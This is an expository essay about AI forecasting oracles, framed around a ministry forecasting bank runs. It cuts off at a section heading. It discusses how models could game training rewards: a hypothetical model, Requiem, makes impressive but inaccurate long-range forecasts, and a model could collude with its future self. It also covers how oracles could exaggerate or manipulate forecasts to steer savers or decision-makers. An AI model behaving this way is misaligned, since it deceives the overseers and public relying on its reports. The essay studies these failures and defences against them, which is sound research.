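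Nobody yet has results like these for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post, describes the ideal test as removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and asking it to forecast them. Until someone does that, researchers can get quick answers from simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave language models a written report on it and asked about later turns. Then they let the game continue and scored the forecasts.

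In a game with fixed rules and computer-controlled players, nine models had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.205 on yes-or-no questions about 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the models did at the two longer ranges. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports. A banking system is much more complex than this game, so the exact figures don't carry over, but they show that a forecaster can be useful at short range and still do worse than constant 50% guesses at long range.

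Lee and colleagues also suggest restarting the same game many times with different random numbers, which no one can do with a real bank. If a treasury ran out in 700 of 1,000 continuations, the right forecast would have been about a 70% chance.

### When better models make worse forecasts

The model with the best short-range record may not be the ministry's best choice for a long-range question. Its forecasts may get worse at longer range, and Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that other models can then do better. They asked models to forecast quantities instead of answering yes or no. Each model gave five values, including one that the true figure had a 10% chance of falling below and one with a 90% chance.

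Models that scored higher on general AI tests also tended to make better forecasts 30 turns ahead in the Freeciv games, with a correlation of +0.67 between the two rankings. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to forecast worse. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range from −0.72 to −0.02, but similar reversals appeared elsewhere.

The cause seems to be growth that speeds up and then stops abruptly. More capable models are better at spotting accelerating growth, so they project it further, and their highest estimates are far too high when a war or a crash ends it. Merrill and colleagues tested this with simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced infections. More capable models did worse on these epidemics, but they did better when the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar fall.

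The same pattern appeared with real house prices in 19 American cities. The models were given prices up to December 2005, without being told what the numbers were, and forecast the next three years. The correlation was −0.67, but it disappeared when the researchers told the models that these were house prices in a named city, possibly because the models recognised the bubble. Naming the data didn't help with hyperinflation, though. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

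Most of these real-world examples were cases where growth was known to have broken, which could exaggerate the problem. The measles data were not chosen that way. They covered 35 seasons of outbreaks before there was a vaccine, and the correlation still fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty weeks.

Lending after a deposit guarantee could easily follow this pattern, growing faster every year until it collapses. The ministry might not notice the weakness in its oracle's record, because most forecasting tests use yes-or-no questions, and better models still did better on those in the Freeciv games. An oracle that says lending will probably be higher in five years can be right about the direction but wrong by a factor of ten about how much the state might have to pay.

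In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), choosing between two models by their short-range scores would have meant choosing the worse long-range forecaster. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the task beat the general model GLM-5.3 on short-range questions, 56.4 to 48.9, but GLM-5.3 won on long-range questions, 57.4 to 52.3.

### The oracle's own later forecasts

An oracle may also forecast badly at long range because nothing in its training rewarded it for doing well. In *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun imagines a model called Requiem. Its forecasts for the next few weeks are superb, but when asked about an election three months away, it gives a polished and persuasive answer that turns out to be wrong. Its developers could check only forecasts that resolved within a month, so they had rewarded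 longer ones for how good they looked. As a result, Requiem had learned to make its long-range forecasts impressive, even though it could have made more accurate ones.

Arun's proposal is to replace one distant forecast with a chain of near ones. Suppose the ministry asks in September whether a bank will need a rescue by December:

1. In September, the oracle predicts the probability that it will give in October.
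2. In October, it predicts the probability that it will give in November. The developers reward the September answer according to how close it was to the October one.
3. In November, it gives the probability of a rescue by December. The developers use this to reward the October answer.
4. In December, they reward the November answer according to whether the state rescued the bank.

The idea works because an honest forecast is the average of the forecasts that might replace it. Suppose the bank will publish its accounts before October. There is a 0.4 probability that they will be bad and raise the chance of a rescue to 50%, and a 0.6 probability that they will be good and lower it to 16.7%. The chance of a rescue today must then be

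0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 16.7% = 30%.

If the oracle expected its forecast to rise on average, it would already have a reason to raise it. The oracle therefore gives the same answer whether it predicts the rescue or its next forecast, as long as the next forecast is honest.

The penalty has to take the right form. If it equals the squared difference, the oracle's best answer in September is 30%, which has an expected penalty of 0.027, compared with 0.037 for an answer of 40%. But if the developers penalised the absolute difference instead, the oracle's best answer would be 16.7%, because that is where its forecast will probably end up. The ministry would then get a forecast that left out the less likely but much more worrying case.

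Arun compares the method to temporal difference learning, a standard way of training AI systems that play games. A program learning backgammon doesn't wait until the end of the game to improve its estimate of an early position. It moves the estimate towards the one it makes a move later:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (later estimate − old estimate)

If α is 0.1 and a forecast of 30% is followed by one of 50%, the first forecast would move to 32%. But backgammon games end quickly, and a program can play millions of them.

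### A chain with no end

The whole chain depends on the last step, where the December outcome decides the reward for the November forecast. That keeps the November forecast honest. The October forecast is honest because the oracle expects the November one to be, and so on back to September. Without the last step, the oracle could forecast 5% every month. Each forecast would match the next, and the developers would keep rewarding the oracle even if the bank was about to fail.

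A chain of yearly forecasts about the guarantee would not end until 2046. By 2030, the developers would have compared the oracle's forecasts only with one another. Tonight's forecast would still be honest if the oracle expected the developers to keep their promises, the chain to continue to the end and its successors to be honest. But the chain could end early, because ministries reorganise, companies close and developers replace their models. Developers could train the oracle on chains that finish within a year and hope that it behaves the same way on longer ones, but Christiano thought this kind of transfer was risky when he wrote about inaccessible information.

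Arun also worries that a model might cooperate with its later self. In the example with the bank's accounts, an oracle that minimized its total expected penalty over both forecasts would still say 30% in September. In October, it would move only halfway to its new estimate, to 40% after bad accounts or 23.3% after good ones. The total expected penalty would drop from 0.210 to 0.197, because a smaller change makes the September forecast score better. The ministry would get a sound first forecast but, if the accounts were bad, too weak a warning in October. Without a last step, cooperation would carry no penalty, and the oracle could pick any number and stick to it. Arun is unsure how serious the risk is in practice, since an oracle can't do much to shape the world by answering the same question repeatedly.

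Small biases can also add up. If each forecast in a chain is one percentage point more optimistic than the one it predicts, a forecast twenty steps from the end will be twenty points too optimistic. Training should correct this, because each forecast will on average miss the next one by a point. But unbiased forecasts also change when news arrives. If they typically changed as much as in the bank example, developers would need about a thousand comparisons to detect a one-point bias clearly.

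The last step can also reward the wrong thing. If the developers count a rescue only when officials call it one, the oracle will learn to predict what officials will call it. In Arun's most extreme case, an oracle forecasting whether AI systems will seize control from people might aim to please whoever hands out rewards afterwards.

For questions that resolve within a year or so, recursive forecasting seems a sensible way to get better answers from a model that optimizes for short-term reward. It still doesn't let a minister check an answer the same night. The minister could look at how accurate the first forecasts were in earlier, completed chains, but that record again covers only questions that have resolved.

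### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Forecasts can be compared with those of other forecasters long before the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a method called reciprocal scoring for distant threats. Organisers divide excellent forecasters at random into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score a prediction about the next 25 years within days, by checking how close each team came to the other's median.

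The organisers want everyone to give their best estimate of the truth. If the teams can't communicate, and each knows that the other has careful members, the most natural way to predict the other team's answers is to study the question as carefully as they will. But the teams could agree more easily if everyone said 50% or repeated a figure from a newspaper. Karger and colleagues say the rules have to make such shortcuts and secret agreements impractical or unattractive.

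Their short-run evidence is encouraging. They report that people's scores for predicting other forecasters are highly correlated with their scores for predicting events. This fits the earlier experiment in which forecasters successfully predicted what a researcher would conclude about a history book. The evidence doesn't show that the method works over decades, because forecasters who often see short-range outcomes have had a chance to correct their shared mistakes, and nobody has had that chance with 25-year forecasts. Karger and colleagues want people to treat these scores warily, as a supplement to real outcomes.

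The method can also penalise someone for knowing more than the others. Suppose an official on one team has seen queues outside two branches of the bank and thinks the chance of a run is 60%. She expects the other team, which hasn't heard about the queues, to say 20%. If she loses points for the squared difference from their median, she expects to lose 0.16 points by saying 60% and none by saying 20%. If she says 20%, the ministry loses the information it needed. Organisers could reduce this problem by having everyone share their evidence first, but people can't share experience that they can't put into words.

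Mistakes that all the forecasters share are harder to deal with. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. If two teams of these forecasters had been predicting each other's answers, both would have said about 5% and scored nearly perfectly. One surprise doesn't prove that 5% was wrong, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But according to the same post, leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests a shared error.

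Reciprocal scoring between AI systems would be especially open to this. Copies of one model share their training, so they can predict one another's answers even with little information about banks. They might also settle on the same shortcut without communicating. Models from different companies would be a better choice, though their training data includes many of the same texts.

The ministry would also have to choose whose opinions count. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the ten best AI systems together scored −0.26 against the professionals, but all 274 together scored −12.08. A forecaster rewarded for predicting the larger group's answers would have had to copy its mistakes. Track records help with this choice for short-range questions, but they may not help much for questions about the next century. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters still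 disagreed after four months of argument, so a forecaster's answer would have depended on which group the forecaster was predicting.

### Checking that forecasts fit together

The ministry can find some of the oracle's mistakes tonight, without asking anyone else, by checking whether its answers contradict each other. Suppose the oracle gives a 40% chance of another bank rescue within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. These can't both be right, because any rescue in the first ten years also happens within twenty.

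The ministry can be sure that these forecasts are worse than they need to be, whatever happens. If it replaced both with 37.5%, the total Brier score for the two questions would improve in every possible future:

| What happens | Score with 40% and 35% | Score with 37.5% for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rescue within twenty years | 0.2825 | 0.2813 |
| First rescue in years 11 to 20 | 0.5825 | 0.5313 |
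| First rescue in years 1 to 10 | 0.7825 | 0.7813 |

The improvement is tiny in two of the three cases, and 37.5% may not be close to the truth, since the real chances might be 10% and 19%. The ministry can learn from the check that something is wrong, but not which forecast to change.

A less obvious mistake involves risks that build up over time. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If that chance stays the same whatever happened in earlier years, the chance of at least one war in a century is

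1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 63.4%.

Some people add up the yearly figures and get 100%, while others stay close to the original 1%. The ministry could ask its oracle for the chance of a rescue in each year, assuming none has happened before then, and separately for the chance over twenty years. If the oracle answered 10% for every year and 50% overall, its answers would be inconsistent, because a 10% chance each year gives an 88% chance over twenty years.

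Inconsistent answers are a good reason to ask more questions, and they may show that the oracle worked out each answer separately. Tetlock and colleagues found that the top forecasters in their study came closer to combining risks correctly. But correcting an inconsistency can make a forecast worse. If an oracle puts the chance of a rescue at 10% a year and 50% within twenty years, its answers are inconsistent, because 10% a year implies 88% within twenty years. But if the true risk were 2% a year, the chance within twenty years would be 33%, and changing the 50% to 88% would make the forecast less accurate.

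An oracle's answers can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. An oracle that gives an event a 1% chance per year and an 18% chance over twenty years passes a consistency check, but so does one that gives 10% and 88%, or 15% and 96%. Training an oracle until it never contradicts itself might only make it better at working out the consequences of a bad first guess.

Even if we knew the outcome, we could not tell which of these oracles had been right. Tetlock and colleagues make this point about nuclear war. There was no nuclear war from 1997 to 2022, but nobody can tell whether the risk was negligible or whether it was 5% a year and people were lucky. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been about 28%.

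## What is the right answer when the answer changes the outcome?

Once the oracle's forecasts are public, the chance of a bank run depends on which forecast the savers have heard, so the finance ministry can't simply ask how likely a run is.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. They describe the effect with a function, *f*. If the oracle publishes a probability *p*, then *f*(*p*) is the probability of the event once people have reacted. Suppose the oracle says 30%, and the news frightens enough savers to raise the chance to 45%. Then *f*(0.3) = 0.45, and the forecast is 15 percentage points too low, even if 30% was right before anyone heard it. An accurate forecast has to satisfy

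*p* = *f*(*p*),

which makes it a fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this as their standard of honesty, because at a fixed point the forecaster still believes the forecast after publishing it. A question may have one such forecast, several or none.

### When an accurate forecast exists

Even when people react to a public prediction, a correct one exists if the predicted quantity stays within limits and people's reactions change continuously with the prediction, without jumps. Two articles from 1954 proved this, as Palacio-Vera (2023) summarises in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. One was *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), and the other was Herbert Simon's article on the effect of polls on elections. Some social scientists had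 argued that people's reactions made correct public predictions about society impossible.

The proof is short for a single probability. If the oracle says 0%, the real chance can't be lower, so *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or positive. If it says 100%, the real chance can't be higher, so *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or negative. If *f* has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some *p* from 0% to 100%. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both articles used, extends this to forecasts with any number of outcomes.

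The ministry itself can easily cause a jump. Suppose it guarantees the deposits whenever the oracle's estimate of the chance of a run is 50% or more. The chance is 70% without the guarantee and 5% with it. If the estimate is 70%, the ministry steps in and the chance falls to 5%. If the estimate is 5%, the ministry does nothing and the chance stays at 70%. Any estimate will be wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

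Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. The ministry could create one by acting less predictably. Suppose it never offers the guarantee when the forecast is below 45%, always offers it above 55%, and in between decides by lottery, with the chance of a guarantee rising steadily with the forecast. A forecast of 48.3% is then accurate, because it leads to a guarantee one time in three. But few ministers would decide on a guarantee by lottery just to make a forecast accurate. It would make more sense to ask for two forecasts, one assuming the guarantee and one assuming no guarantee, though only one of them could ever be tested.

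Even if an accurate forecast exists, the oracle may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster in the 1954 model has to know the whole function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Savers who half trust the oracle will react differently from those who trust it completely, so the accurate forecast may differ too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

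Palacio-Vera also shows why bank runs are unusual. He distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it are hermits. Their reactions tend to cancel out, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. Savers in a bank run are trackers. If they fully believe the oracle, it can make a correct public forecast even when it could not have made a correct private one, because each saver learns from the forecast what the others will do.

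### Scoring a forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last part is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are accurate. Other forecasts in the middle of the range are inaccurate. If the newspaper prints 30%, the chance of a run is about 25%, and if it prints 75%, the chance is about 77%.

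Developers might hope to get an accurate forecast by using a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities under which honest reports score best, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The quadratic score is one of these. For a yes-or-no question, it equals one minus twice the Brier score, so higher is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.5. Applying it to the newspaper's function gives these results:

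| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, although the first probably leaves the bank safe and the second probably ruins it. But the oracle scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, which is false but makes a run 94.6% likely. Among low forecasts, about 3% scores best, and it is also false.

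To see why exaggeration scores better, write *q* for the chance of a run after the forecast. The expected score is then

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The first two terms measure how predictable the outcome is, and they are largest when *q* is close to 0 or 1. The last term is the penalty for being wrong. Changing the forecast from an honest 90% to a false 100% makes the outcome more predictable, which adds 0.078 to the score, and the penalty for the false forecast is only 0.006. If savers ignored the oracle, its forecast would not affect *q*, and the oracle could improve its score only by reducing the penalty.

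### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Let *f*′(*p*) be the slope of *f*, which measures how far the real chance moves when the forecast moves slightly. For the quadratic score, the best forecast between 0% and 100% satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − 0.5).

The left side is the error. It is zero only if the forecast is 50% or if a small change in the forecast would have no effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result for any smooth scoring rule that gives honest reports strictly the highest score when the report doesn't influence the outcome. If *f* is drawn at random from a reasonably varied set of smooth functions, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero. The exceptions are forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be both accurate and best-scoring.

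The forecast can be far off even when its influence on the outcome is modest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a simple case in which the real chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the chance of a run is 80% before the oracle speaks, and then moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast. An honest oracle would say 80%, and the chance would stay there. But under the quadratic score, the oracle does best by saying 95%, which raises the chance to about 84%. The ministry would then have a forecast 11 points too high and a slightly greater danger of a run.

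Chan also considers the opposite reaction, where extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay home if a forecaster says the candidate is almost sure to win. In that case, the best-scoring forecast is less extreme than the honest one. So someone who knows that the oracle optimizes for a high score, but not how people will react, can't tell which way to correct its answer.

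Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under the quadratic score, the error in a yes-or-no forecast is at most half the steepest slope of *f*. If moving the forecast by 10 points never moves the real chance by more than 1 point, the error is at most 5 points. The logarithmic score, the other common choice, has a tighter limit of about 0.22 times that slope.

They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The average error was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The models were simple, with real probabilities that changed in proportion to the forecast, so the figure is weak evidence about real savers. But the simulations show that large errors aren't confined to specially chosen examples.

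### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, developers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different score. The factor (*p* − 0.5) in the equation above comes from the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues use a score whose rewards grow exponentially with the forecast, which makes the factor that replaces it tiny for every forecast.

The drawback is that the scoring rule rewards accuracy heavily for some forecasts and hardly at all for others. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the answer is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near a half. A model trained this way might learn to forecast well only in the range where accuracy is heavily rewarded. The paper also proves that every scoring rule with the same guarantee has this drawback.

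Such a score also rewards some accurate forecasts more than others. If the rewards increase with the probability of a run, the oracle scores best with a forecast near 90%. If the developers reverse the score so that the rewards increase with the probability of no run, the oracle scores best with a forecast near 10%. By choosing the score, the developers would help decide whether savers panic, even if they thought they were only setting up a fair test of accuracy.

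With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The ministry would face this limit if it asked whether a run would come this week, later or not at all. A forecast on a yes-or-no question can only be too high or too low, but with three outcomes it can also be wrong by shifting probability between two of them. The proof constructs a case where such a shift would by itself lower the forecaster's expected score only slightly, while people's reaction to it makes the outcome more predictable. The unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the oracle's influence.

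Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed amount, whatever happens, and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the world more predictable. But Chan assumes that auditors are more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from the truth, and acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. He also leaves open how to penalise an AI system. The ministry might use a debate as the audit, but the judge would need to know whether 95% was an exaggeration, and judges can't check that kind of claim.

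### When both debaters are right

Suppose the ministry plans to publish the result of a debate about the chance of a run, and savers will react as the newspaper's readers do. Alice argues for 10% and Bob for 90%. Alice says that if the ministry publishes 10%, most savers will leave their money where it is and the chance of a run will be 10%. Bob says that if the ministry publishes 90%, savers will rush to withdraw and the chance will be 90%. Both claims are true, so neither debater can refute the other.

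Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, but here neither debater is lying. One of them still has to win, so training penalizes one honest debater and rewards the other for something besides accuracy, perhaps a more vivid argument.

The verdict also affects the outcome. If the judge chooses Bob and the ministry publishes his figure, a run follows nine times out of ten, and Bob looks like an excellent forecaster. If the judge chooses Alice instead, there is no run nine times out of ten, and she looks just as good. If officials repeated this at a hundred similar banks and compared every forecast with what happened, they would find the judge's verdicts well calibrated whichever debater usually won.

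Amplification has a related difficulty. A person who breaks down the question "Will there be a run?" soon reaches "What will savers do when they hear our answer?" To answer that, a copy of the model has to know the final answer, which the person is still working out. The person could start with a provisional answer, ask how savers would react to it, and use the result as the next provisional answer. With the newspaper's function, this process ends at about 10% if it starts at 55%, but at about 90% if it starts at 65%, so the forecast depends on the first guess even if every step is sound.

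Part of Alice and Bob's dispute could be factual. If Bob claims that savers will panic whatever the ministry publishes and Alice argues that they won't, one of them is wrong. But once they agree on how savers would react to each possible forecast, no remaining fact makes 10% more correct than 90%. They are then choosing between two outcomes, and in a democracy the minister should make that choice.

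In this case, almost any minister would choose 10%. Other choices are harder. A trusted forecast that house prices will rise may make itself true by bringing buyers into the market, and a forecast that prices will fall may also make itself true. Owners would prefer rising prices, while people saving for a home would prefer falling ones. In a blog post on oracles, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, Rubi and Johannes, argue that an oracle should ideally choose the forecast that is better for humanity. But someone would then have to specify what "better" means, and one reason for building an oracle instead of an AI system that acts was to avoid that problem.

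Rubi and Johannes suggest a partial safeguard against harmful self-fulfilling forecasts, which is that people who heard that their own plans would end badly would change them. They point out that this doesn't always work. In a bank run, a saver who expects the others to withdraw is right to withdraw too. All the savers would be better off if everyone left their money in the bank, but none of them can make that happen alone.

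The minister might also be tempted to publish an inaccurate forecast. In the newspaper example, publishing 0% would reduce the chance of a run to 8.1%, compared with 10% for the honest forecast. The gain is small and would probably not last. If savers learned that the ministry always published reassuring figures, they would stop believing them. That would change *f* and could leave the ministry without a believable forecast when it needed one.

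Debate would be more useful if the debaters argued about *f* instead of *p*. They could tell the ministry that 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate and explain what would follow from publishing each. This would separate the facts from the choice of which to publish. But it would also require claims about how savers would react to forecasts the ministry never publishes, which would leave the judge with more leaf claims that can't be checked.

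### How an oracle could learn to use its influence

Few developers would deliberately build an oracle that exaggerates to cause a bank run, but they could build one by accident, depending partly on how they train it.

A model can be trained on forecasts that people have read and acted on. In the simplest kind of training, the model gives a forecast, the developers see what happened, and a program calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored given that outcome. The program then adjusts the model towards higher forecasts if there was a run and lower ones if there wasn't. The calculation treats the outcome as if it would have happened anyway, so the model gets no credit for causing it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, methods like this lead to fixed points. In the newspaper example, training would lead to a forecast of 10% or 90%, depending on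 where it started. At 60%, even a small error would grow, because a forecast slightly above 60% makes the chance of a run higher than the forecast.

Reinforcement learning can work differently, because the model tries various forecasts and the developers reinforce whatever scores highest. Forecasts of 100% would score 0.892 on average and forecasts of 90% only 0.82, so the model would learn to forecast 100%. It could learn this without being told about savers or understanding why the higher forecast scores better.

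Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence even though its developers never trained it to do so directly:

- **Search inside the model.** The model might consider several possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, either because its developers built it that way or because it learned to.
- **Selection between models.** Developers who train many models and keep the best scorers, or customers who buy from the company with the best record, might favour models whose forecasts make themselves come true.
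- **A new situation.** A model trained only on past events might behave differently once it knows that people will act on its forecasts.
- **Other training methods.** Developers might in future build powerful models in some way that doesn't rely on small adjustments of the kind described above.

Selection between models seems the easiest of these to overlook. A ministry that tries ten oracles and keeps the one with the best score is selecting in this way, even if every developer trained its oracle to be honest. The effect would be weak if the ministry had tested the oracles on forecasts that nobody acted on.

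This suggests that developers could avoid the problem by training an oracle only on past events, or on forecasts that nobody reads before the outcome is known. An oracle that exaggerated, for example by answering 100% when the chance was 90%, would then score worse on average. Bengio and colleagues' predictor and counterfactual oracles both rely on this.

The reply is right about the incentive during training, but it doesn't settle what the oracle will do afterwards. Rubi and Johannes note that at least two policies would do equally well on past events. One reports the model's actual probability estimate, and the other reports whatever will score highest. They differ only when a forecast can affect the outcome, and training never included such a case. If forecasts of 30% and 80% would each prove accurate if reported, the score-maximising policy would report 80% because it is further from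 50%, while the honest policy gives no reason to prefer either.

Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect a model to learn the honest policy. Both policies have to work out the probabilities, but a score-maximiser also has to work out which report will score highest. During training this extra work achieves nothing, so the simpler policy may be easier to learn. This is plausible for a model that only makes forecasts, but less reassuring if developers start from a general-purpose model that has already learned, on other tasks, to look for any way to raise its score.

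Removing the incentive later may not be enough either. In small experiments by Hudson, models forecast the outcome of each possible action and could gain by steering the decision-maker. When a model had already learned to steer, removing the reward for it worked more slowly and less completely than making models compete with each other. A ministry would therefore want to know what the oracle learned from at every stage of training, not just the last.

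The possible harm depends on what the oracle can influence. A forecast of next month's rainfall can influence little. But an oracle that answers important questions for a government has many opportunities to make the world more predictable. Hudson observes that in the worst case this is an existential risk, because dead people are more predictable than living ones. For a bank, even an oracle whose warnings were always a little too strong would be bad.

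### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

This kind of problem can arise even when an oracle doesn't choose its answers to get a high score, as it does in medicine. Hospitals use statistical models to predict patients' outcomes, and doctors base treatment decisions partly on these predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a model can keep passing accuracy tests while its use makes patients worse off.

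Their main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to give it only to those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. So the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped.

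Suppose a hospital has 100 such patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. When doctors treated everyone, 35 of the first group and 25 of the second survived for six months. The hospital now uses the model to treat only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%, so the fast-growing group goes untreated. In the slow-growing group 35 still survive, but in the fast-growing group only 15 do, which means ten more people die.

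A common test of such models is discrimination, or how well they separate patients who survive from those who don't. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, that probability rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model would appear to the hospital to have improved, because the patients it had marked as hopeless were now dying more often.

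Another test, calibration, would catch the change at first. The model predicted that 50% of people with fast-growing tumours would survive, and now only 30% do. But if the developers respond as usual by updating the model with the latest data, it will predict 30% and be calibrated again. Under the hospital's rule, 30% is a fixed point and the only accurate forecast for these patients, and the hospital can go on for years denying them a treatment that would help.

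van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that good calibration can even be a sign that a model is useless. If doctors change some patients' treatment because of a model, and the model is calibrated both before and after they start using it, then the changes made no difference to anyone's chances. A model that helped patients would have made its own forecasts wrong. A heart-attack model may look worse after a few years, for instance, because doctors gave preventive drugs to the patients it identified as most at risk. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might stop using it.

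The proofs cover a simple setting in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups. In computer experiments within that setting, some harmful models passed the discrimination test even when treatment effects were ordinary. Neither the proofs nor the experiments show how many real models are harmful and still pass the test.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another example, a hypothetical hospital that withholds a scarce blood-oxygenating machine from anyone with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold, so they never get the machine, and their survival may get worse. If the machine later improves enough to save them, nobody finds out, because no transplant patients there have been treated with it.

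A forecast can hide evidence in this way even if it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. Some patients would have died with or without treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from these patients because of a prediction, their deaths seem to confirm it, and the doctors can't tell them from the patients they could have saved. If a run followed a published warning, the finance ministry likewise couldn't tell whether the run would have happened anyway.

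Developers could reduce the problem by tracking which outcomes a forecast may have influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving those outcomes less weight in training, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a forecast that they would do badly. Reducing the weight leaves the model with less data, and the loss is greatest for the questions where people rely on it most.

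The better test is to measure how using the model affects patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model, withholds it from others, and compares how the two groups' patients do. A regulator might try something similar with routine forecasts for hundreds of small banks, though panic at one bank can spread to banks in the other group. There is no comparison group for a guarantee that covers the whole country.

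## Can an oracle predict as if nobody will read its answer?

An oracle gains by exaggerating the danger of a bank run only if savers hear the forecast and the developers then score it. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep those two things apart. With their counterfactual oracle, developers score only the answers that nobody reads. The ministry would use it like this:

1. Officials ask about something that a program can measure later, such as whether there will be a run on the bank by Friday.
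2. The oracle sends its answer to a sealed computer.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Suppose it hides one in 100.
4. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do officials read what it said.
5. If the draw hides the answer, nobody reads it. The program waits until Friday, checks what happened and scores the answer.

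The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*).

Here *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is what happened, and *S* is a proper scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)². *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle therefore scores best by giving the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads its answer, which is a probability for a yes-or-no question.

In the newspaper example, the oracle scored highest by announcing that a run was certain, because the announcement frightened savers, which a hidden answer cannot do. If the chance of a run is 40% when the newspaper prints no forecast, a hidden answer of 40% averages 0.52 under the same quadratic score, and a hidden answer of 100% averages −0.20.

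The draw has to come after the answer. Otherwise the oracle could use the result to be honest when its answer would stay hidden and exaggerate the rest of the time. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* makes the general argument that if developers choose the training cases at random after the system has answered, and the system can't predict the choice, the cases they score can't differ noticeably from the cases people rely on. This makes the draw a better safeguard than training on past events, which can't expose an oracle that exaggerates only when people will hear its answer. Under the draw, such an oracle can't predict which answers people will hear, so it loses points on every hidden answer.

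Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed profit. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6 with the prediction hidden, the network predicted 6, and the company earned 7.8 once the prediction was published. The only accurate prediction to publish, the fixed point, would have been 10.5.

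### A hundred scores from ten thousand questions

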